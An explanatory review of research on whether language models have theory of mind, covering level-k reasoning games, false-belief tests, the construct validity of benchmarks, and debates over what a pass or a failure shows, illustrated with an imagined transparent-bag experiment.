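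Another drawback of the guessing game as a test is that economists have written about it for decades, so a model may remember which numbers people choose and that the textbook answer is 0. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) therefore introduces games with unfamiliar payoffs in which each level leads to a different choice. In one, two players each pick a number from 50 to 70 and receive that many points. A player gets 24 extra points for picking exactly 2 less than the opponent, and 8 extra for picking exactly 1 less. A level-0 player picks 70, a level-1 player 68, a level-2 player 66, and so on. Against an opponent who picks 70, choosing 68 earns 92 points. Choosing 66 earns only 66, which is less than a player would get by ignoring the opponent and picking 70.

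Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B against simulated opponents from level 0 to level 9. The models either read a description of how the opponent reasoned or had to infer it from 30 past moves. The table shows the lowest and highest shares of correct choices among the four models, with the clearest records of past moves.

| Game | Told how the opponent reasons | Inferring it from past moves |
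|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 50 to 70 | 49.0–91.0% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54.0–92.5% | 10.0–18.0% |
| Competing demands on a shared total | 49.0–88.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Five players in a ring | 41.1–86.7% | 55.0–65.6% |

When told the opponent's level, three of the models could usually reason to the required depth, even at levels far beyond those people normally reach. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score in every game. Above level 4, it tended to play at the opponent's level instead of one above it, although it calculated each step correctly. These errors began roughly when the researchers switched from describing the opponent's sophistication in words to giving its level as a number, so the model may have misread the instruction.

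Inferring the level was much harder in two of the games. The models also reasoned several steps too far against opponents who weren't reasoning at all, even though they had correctly written out what those opponents would do. This mistake could lead to poor results against people, who tend to reason through only a few steps. Accuracy was higher when the written reasoning mentioned what the opponent expected the model to do (21.4% against 10.4% for DeepSeek, for example). But the researchers didn't control when models mentioned this, and models may have done so more often in the easier games.

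Dealing with people also involves revising one's view of them. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested this with older Qwen 2.5 models in a four-player game. In each of ten rounds, every player receives 20 tokens and can put some into a common pot. Each token in the pot gives each of the four players 0.4 tokens, so the group gains but the contributor loses. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens and then cut back over time. The models kept their contributions level or raised them, even when they knew a round was the last.

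Teo concludes that the models retrieve a level of reasoning suited to the type of game and don't update it during play. Training that encourages cooperation could also explain the result. Steady cooperation isn't necessarily a social failure, since four players who contribute everything earn 32 tokens each per round, compared with 20 if nobody contributes.

### Choosing the depth

Before working out a number, a player in the guessing game has to decide how many steps of reasoning to take. *Mind Your Theory* argues that this decision is part of theory of mind. On this view, a person first decides whether to consider somebody else's mind, and how deeply, and then works out what the other person believes.

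People who are cooperating can often manage with very few levels, because they can rely on shared goals or social norms. People who are competing have more reason to consider what an opponent expects, but following more levels takes time and effort. A person may miss a deception by following too few levels, or see hostility where there is none by following too many. For example, when Ben offers to carry Amy's bag, she may wonder why he wants her to think he is kind.

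Most story tests don't require the respondent to decide how many levels to follow, because the question specifies the number. *Mind Your Theory* had GPT-4o name the order of 100 questions from each of two tests. The model was right 92% of the time on Hi-ToM and 86% on FANToM, or 100% and 92% when it reasoned step by step. Its scores were the same with and without the story, so they don't show whether a model would choose the right depth in a situation that didn't specify one.

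The two-player guessing game is a better test of that choice. Of two different numbers, the lower is always closer to two-thirds of their average, so a player who picks 0 can't lose and doesn't need to think about the opponent. Yet only 10% of the students and 37% of the conference audiences in Grosskopf and Nagel's experiment chose 0. The five models tested by Alekseenko and colleagues averaged between 18.7 and 26.0 against students. GPT-4o mini, for instance, chose 22 after considering what students might pick and how they might reason about one another, though the rules alone were enough to settle on 0.

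A test that leaves out the choice of how many levels to follow will be a poor guide to how well somebody deals with people, even if that choice is a matter of general good judgement rather than part of theory of mind. The models that ignored Mary's ignorance of the mould in SimpleToM followed too few levels rather than too many.

### When extra depth could pay

People usually stop after one or two levels, perhaps partly because their memory and patience are limited. A language model can reread the whole record of a negotiation and write out who knows what, so it might benefit from following more levels where people can't. It may also face opponents, including other models, that reason more deeply than most people.

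In a negotiation, Carol might secretly tell Amy the highest price Ben will pay. Before making an offer, Amy has to consider whether Ben thinks she knows it, which is a second-order question. If Ben asks Carol whether she told Amy, Carol's answer may depend on whether she thinks he already suspects it. Amy then has a practical reason to ask what Carol thinks Ben thinks Amy knows, which is a third-order question.

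Larger groups raise many more such questions. Among ten people, if no one appears twice in a row in a chain, there are 10 possible chains at order one, 90 at order two and 810 at order three. No person could keep track of them all, but a model might. Few of the 810 would affect any decision, though, so the model would still have to choose which to consider. It might also gain more from following many people at order two than a few at order five.

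Harmen de Weerd and colleagues, who have studied negotiation with simulated agents, state their conclusion in the title of a 2022 paper, *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (cited in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A likely reason is that agents in a predictable negotiation can learn from past offers what the other side will accept, without reasoning about what it thinks. This supports some depth, but higher-order reasoning begins at order two, so it isn't an argument for order five or six.

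The evidence for language models is thinner. Zhang and Sarkar found that models can reason many steps ahead when told to, and that this helps against an opponent who reasons almost as deeply. But their opponents were simulated, and those used by Kim and by Alekseenko and colleagues were only described in the prompt, so none of these experiments measured whether a model that reasons more deeply does better against real people. The planning tests by Slater and colleagues included no beliefs above the second order.

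*Mind or Message?* (2026) describes a way to measure how much understanding a partner helps in negotiations between models. The researchers list every deal that neither side could improve on without making the other worse off, so they can calculate exactly how much the negotiators missed. They also question each model about its partner under changed circumstances, to connect a poor deal to a particular misunderstanding. The same method could show whether following another level of belief leads to better deals when a partner's plans depend on nested beliefs.

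## What can a pass or a failure establish?

Comparing a model with a six-year-old or an adult means arguing from a test score to an ability. Written out, the argument is:

1. In people, the test measures theory of mind.
2. It measures the same thing in a language model.
3. The model's score holds across different forms of the task.
4. So the model has theory of mind.

Researchers dispute each premise. They also dispute the opposite argument, that a model lacks theory of mind because it failed a test.

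An imagined result helps show where they disagree. A model reads 100 ordinary false-belief stories about mislabelled bags, like the one about Sam and the popcorn labelled "chocolate", and gets 95 right. It then reads 100 versions in which the bag is transparent and gets only 10 right, because it usually answers that Sam thinks the bag contains chocolate.

How much weight a result deserves depends on how likely it would be with and without the ability. By Bayes' theorem,

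odds after = odds before × P(result if the model has the ability) / P(result if it doesn't)

If 90% of children who understand false beliefs would pass a test, and 10% of other children would, a pass multiplies the odds that a child understands false beliefs by 9. A model may have learned from its training text how such stories usually go, so it might have a 60% chance of passing without the ability. If the chance of passing with the ability is still 90%, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Failures can be weak evidence too. If half of models with the ability would fail an altered story, and 90% of those without it would, a failure multiplies the odds by about 0.56. These percentages are invented, and most of the disagreements are about what the real ones are. Ullman's presumption against minds in machines affects the odds assigned before the test.

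### What the test measures in people

Bloom and German challenged the first premise in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (2000). Their first reason is that passing requires more than theory of mind. In the false-photograph task, someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. Nobody has a false belief, yet three-year-olds fail both this task and the Sally-Anne story.

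Three-year-olds, who fail the Sally-Anne story, also fail the "screens task". An experimenter puts a marble in a box and hides the box and a basket behind a screen. In front of the screen, the child sees another marble go into a copy of the box and then move to a copy of the basket. The experimenter then asks where the hidden marble is. To answer "in the box", the child only has to ignore the marble in view. Three-year-olds may therefore fail the Sally-Anne story because they have trouble ignoring what is in front of them.

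Older autistic children, however, pass the photograph and screens tasks but fail the Sally-Anne story. Bloom and German took this as evidence that these children have a specific difficulty understanding false beliefs. So even among people, the same wrong answer can have different causes in different groups.

Bloom and German's second reason is that theory of mind covers more than false beliefs. In a 1996 experiment, two-year-olds saw a toy put on a high shelf while a parent was present or absent. When they asked the parent for help, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards it if the parent had been absent. They seemed to take the parent's knowledge into account, about two years before most children pass the standard task. *Factive Theory of Mind* also argues that representing what others see, hear or know can be evidence of theory of mind.

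Psychologists who think children's understanding changes at about four replied that simplified false-belief tasks lower the age of passing by only six months to a year. Alison Gopnik described the understanding these tasks reveal as "fragile and fragmentary". In the debate as Westra (2016) describes it in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, one side holds that children acquire the concept of belief at about four, and the other that younger children have it but lack the attention and self-control the task requires.

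Bloom and German concluded that success on the task is informative about a child or an animal, while failure may not be. The claim about success is plausible for a chimpanzee, which hasn't read any stories about mislabelled bags, but less so for a language model, whose training data may include many.

By their reasoning, the imagined model's failures would be weak evidence that it lacks theory of mind until other difficulties had been ruled out. A version of the photograph task could help. A tester would ask the model which food is visible in a photograph Sam takes of the transparent bag. If the model answers "popcorn" but says Sam expects chocolate, its difficulty is with Sam's belief. If it answers "chocolate" to both questions, it may have missed that the bag's contents are visible.

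In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, Quesque and Rossetti (2020) were more sceptical about successes. They found that most classic tests don't require participants to represent another person's mental state, and that some don't require them to represent any mental state. A test avoids both faults only if it requires respondents to represent somebody else's mental state.

The ordinary bag stories don't meet this standard if a model can pass them by repeating the label. A model that always did so would score 100% on the ordinary stories and 0% on the transparent ones, close to the imagined model's 95% and 10%. The imagined model's 95% therefore wouldn't show that it had represented Sam's belief.

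### Do different tests agree?

If several tests measure the same ability, people who do well on one should tend to do well on the others. *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* (Apperly, Devine and Butterfill, 2026) discusses Yeung and colleagues' review of 273 studies, which used 75 different measures of theory of mind in adults. The measures often failed to correlate with one another. *What is theory of mind?* (Navarro, 2022) cites research suggesting that such tests may reflect general cognitive ability instead of a single theory-of-mind ability. According to Rivière and colleagues, some critics doubt that theory of mind is a coherent ability.

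Low correlations can also come from poor measurement. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that isn't random error, and

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Two tests that measured exactly the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.4, would correlate at only 0.4. Correlations also shrink when nearly everyone gets full marks. Apperly and colleagues report that such problems were common enough in the adult studies that they could also explain most of the low correlations.

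The evidence from children is better. Their scores on sets of false-belief tasks fit a single underlying factor. Across 76 longitudinal studies using various tasks, children's earlier and later scores correlated at 0.40. In later childhood and adolescence, higher scores also go with better social skills, even after researchers account for language, self-control and social motivation.

Some recent studies have found reliable relationships between tests in adults too. In one, 2,612 adolescents and adults responded to nine new stories, and their answers fitted a single factor. This is weaker evidence than agreement between different kinds of test would be, because all nine stories belong to the same kind.

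The first premise is therefore most secure for sets of false-belief tasks given to young children. It is less secure for a single test given to adults, which researchers often use to claim that a model has reached adult level.

### Why a test can work for children and not for models

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, by Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman, uses the mirror test to show how the second premise can fail. An experimenter puts a red dot on a child's forehead and shows the child a mirror. A child who reaches for their own forehead has presumably recognised themselves. But an engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, though the test may still be valid for children.

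Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, also question the assumption that researchers should evaluate models on tests made for people. But the robot example shows only that a test can fail to carry over, so researchers still have to check each test.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recommends two checks that psychologists already use. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together across models (convergent validity), and these correlations should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity).

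The second check is hard to pass because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Scores on two belief tests could correlate strongly across models, as they did for Kosinski's two kinds of task, just because both tests require careful reading. Researchers would need to show that scores on belief tests correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on reading or arithmetic tests.

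Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, found that many test designers don't compare their benchmarks with others for similar abilities. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, published at leading conferences up to 2024. About 35% of the articles made this comparison, about 53% gave some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. These figures cover benchmarks of all kinds, so they don't show whether theory-of-mind tests are better or worse than the rest.

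Bean and colleagues also advise researchers to test separately the other skills a task requires and to check whether errors are due to those skills. For the imagined model, researchers would ask whether people can see through transparent plastic. If it answers incorrectly, its 10% score may reflect missing information about plastic. If it answers correctly, the failure is more likely to involve Sam's belief, though the model may still have failed to apply that fact to the story.

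### Matching answers or matching computation

Hu, Sosa and Ullman think researchers disagree about whether models have theory of mind partly because they mean different things by "having" it. Suppose a person observes an action A and infers a mental state M through a process f, so that f(A) = M. A model given the same action produces M′ through a process f′, so that f′(A) = M′. Some researchers ask whether the answers match (M = M′), and others whether the processes do (f = f′).

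The claim that a model has theory of mind can therefore mean three things, each stronger than the one before:

- It gives the same answers as people.
- It reaches them by the same process.
- That process uses a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and works backwards from an action to the likeliest mental state.

Most studies that reported success tested only the first claim. Critics who altered the stories were trying to test the second, so both sides could be right about the same model.

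Hu and colleagues think researchers should focus on the process a model uses to answer, because no test can cover all the behaviour that theory of mind makes possible. They give the example of a program that answers multiplication problems by looking them up in a table. Whenever it gets a problem wrong, someone adds the answer to the table, so its score keeps rising even though it never learns to multiply.

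They worry that developers of closed models may do something similar by training the models on questions that critics submit. They therefore recommend testing fixed versions of models, preferably open ones. They also recommend tests that change the situation but keep the principle. In one, researchers train a system on scenes where someone saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit, then test it on scenes where someone goes through a hole in a barrier.

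One difficulty with this approach is that psychologists haven't agreed on what f, the process people use to attribute mental states to others, is. People may use a theory of minds, imagine what they would do themselves, or infer mental states directly from visible cues. Experiments on a model's activations can show how it reaches an answer, but without a settled account of the human process, nobody can say whether the model's process matches it.

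If only answers matter, the imagined model matches people on the ordinary stories, but researchers can't say whether it differs from people on the transparent ones until they know how people do on them. If the process matters, the model's sharp drop on the transparent stories suggests that it used a different process than people do.

Even so, Hu and colleagues warn against drawing this conclusion too quickly, because a model or person can get the transparent-bag story wrong for reasons other than faulty reasoning about beliefs.

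A test story's wording can also mislead. In one altered story, a hard drive holds audio files, but "confusingly" its label says "video files". The word "confusingly" may suggest that the engineer who finds the drive will be confused, although her boss tells her to ignore the label. Someone who watched the scene instead of reading it wouldn't get this hint.

### When a failure isn't a lack of ability

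Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, agree that a model can pass a test without having the ability being tested. But they think researchers too rarely consider that a model can have the ability and still fail. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, so failing a test doesn't rule it out. They call the habit of treating every failure as a lack of competence "auxiliary oversight" and describe three other causes of failure.

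A test may also require a skill it isn't meant to measure. Models often do better on grammar when researchers compare the probabilities a model assigns to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when they ask the model which sentence is better English. In another experiment, people outperformed models on sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received training and feedback. When the prompt included a few examples, models did as well as people or better.

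A model may also need more computation to answer correctly. One experimental model can repeat part of its internal processing before it answers. It was given a sentence about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars, and it had to fill in what was "too big". It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions, but with more it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks".

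One process in a model can interfere with another. For example, a network trained on a type of addition can develop a general method while it still holds memorised answers. Those answers lower its score on new problems until further training removes them.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the tendency to dismiss a model's method because people use a different one. They argue that a model can add if its method is general, even if unusual, but not if it looks up memorised sums. They would therefore accept a process for tracking beliefs that differs from the human one, provided it works in new situations. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, want to know whether the model's process matches the human one.

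One objection is that human thought is the only appropriate standard, because people are the only clear example of thinking with language and models learn from human text. A reply is that human abilities are a reasonable place to start looking, but other systems needn't share every feature of them.

A more serious worry is that someone could excuse any failure by citing an auxiliary factor. Millière and Rathkopf's grammar example suggests that such a factor excuses a failure only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. The transparent bag is a borderline case, because knowing about plastic is independent of theory of mind, but inferring that Sam knows what she can see arguably isn't.

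Millière and Rathkopf would presumably want to know which step had failed before they judged the imagined model. The model might have a general way of tracking beliefs that is overridden by a tendency to accept labels as accurate. They could count this as interference and still credit the model with the ability. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model might object that an ability it so rarely uses has little practical value.

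If many adults also get the transparent-bag story wrong, a model shouldn't have to get it right every time to count as having a human-like ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for judging animals or machines against an inflated idea of human ability, "anthropofabulation".

### Choosing an answer or finding one

Both sets of bag stories offer two obvious answers, popcorn and chocolate. Apperly and colleagues argue that real mindreading (their term for theory of mind in use) is harder because nobody narrows down the possibilities. Even Maxi could reasonably think his chocolate has moved, perhaps because he knows where his mother prefers to keep food. People ignore this possibility because they understand how such stories work.

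Apperly and colleagues think people work out what others are thinking in much the same way as they choose a present. In their example, Bruno needs a fiftieth-birthday gift for Tulip, the head of his department. He first has to think of possible presents and then choose one that Tulip and her colleagues will find appropriate. He thinks she would most enjoy a wine-tasting class, but it might be awkward to draw attention to her liking for alcohol in an office where some people don't drink, so he chooses opera tickets.

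On this view, a good interpretation of a person is one that a group of people, including that person, would agree on after enough discussion. Context can change which interpretation that is. In one experiment, twenty adults saw a picture of a man with his daughter, and 60% thought he was focused on what she was saying. Another twenty first read that he had invited her out to tell her he was divorcing her mother, and 80% of them thought he was worried about the news he had to give her.

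Apperly and colleagues write about people, but their argument also limits what the imagined model's 95% score can show. The model could choose between two beliefs that the story had made obvious, but it might do much worse if it had to suggest why a friend hadn't called.

The 10% would still count against the model if people who discussed the transparent bag would agree that Sam expects popcorn, even if many of them had first answered "chocolate". The standard is the answer people would accept after discussion, not how many get it right alone.

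This standard has its own problem, since a group can agree and still be wrong. If Maxi secretly watched his mother move the chocolate, he knows where it is, whatever everyone else thinks. Including Maxi in the discussion helps only if he is honest and remembers correctly. A test based on this view would also have to be scored differently. Models would need to suggest their own interpretations, and people who knew the situation would need to judge those interpretations.

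### Following up the imagined result

Further tests could narrow down why the imagined model failed. The table shows what each result would suggest.

| Follow-up | If the model gets it right | If it gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sam looks inside an ordinary bag before she reads the label | It doesn't just repeat labels | Its 95% may have come from repeating labels |
| Sam photographs the transparent bag, and the model says which food is visible | It understands the bag but not what Sam can learn from it | Its problem may begin with the bag |
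| The story states that Sam recognises the popcorn | It can use her knowledge once the story states it | The label outweighs even knowledge that the story states |
| The model reasons at length before it answers | Direct prompting understated what it can do | Lack of time to reason is probably not the main problem |

People should answer the same stories, with similar instructions and practice.

In experiments by Kosinski and by Pi and colleagues, GPT-4 did well on versions of the first and third follow-ups. Its most likely difficulty is therefore inferring what someone knows from what they can see. If that inference is part of theory of mind, GPT-4 lacked part of the ability or failed to use it. Otherwise, the transparent-container tests mostly measured something else.
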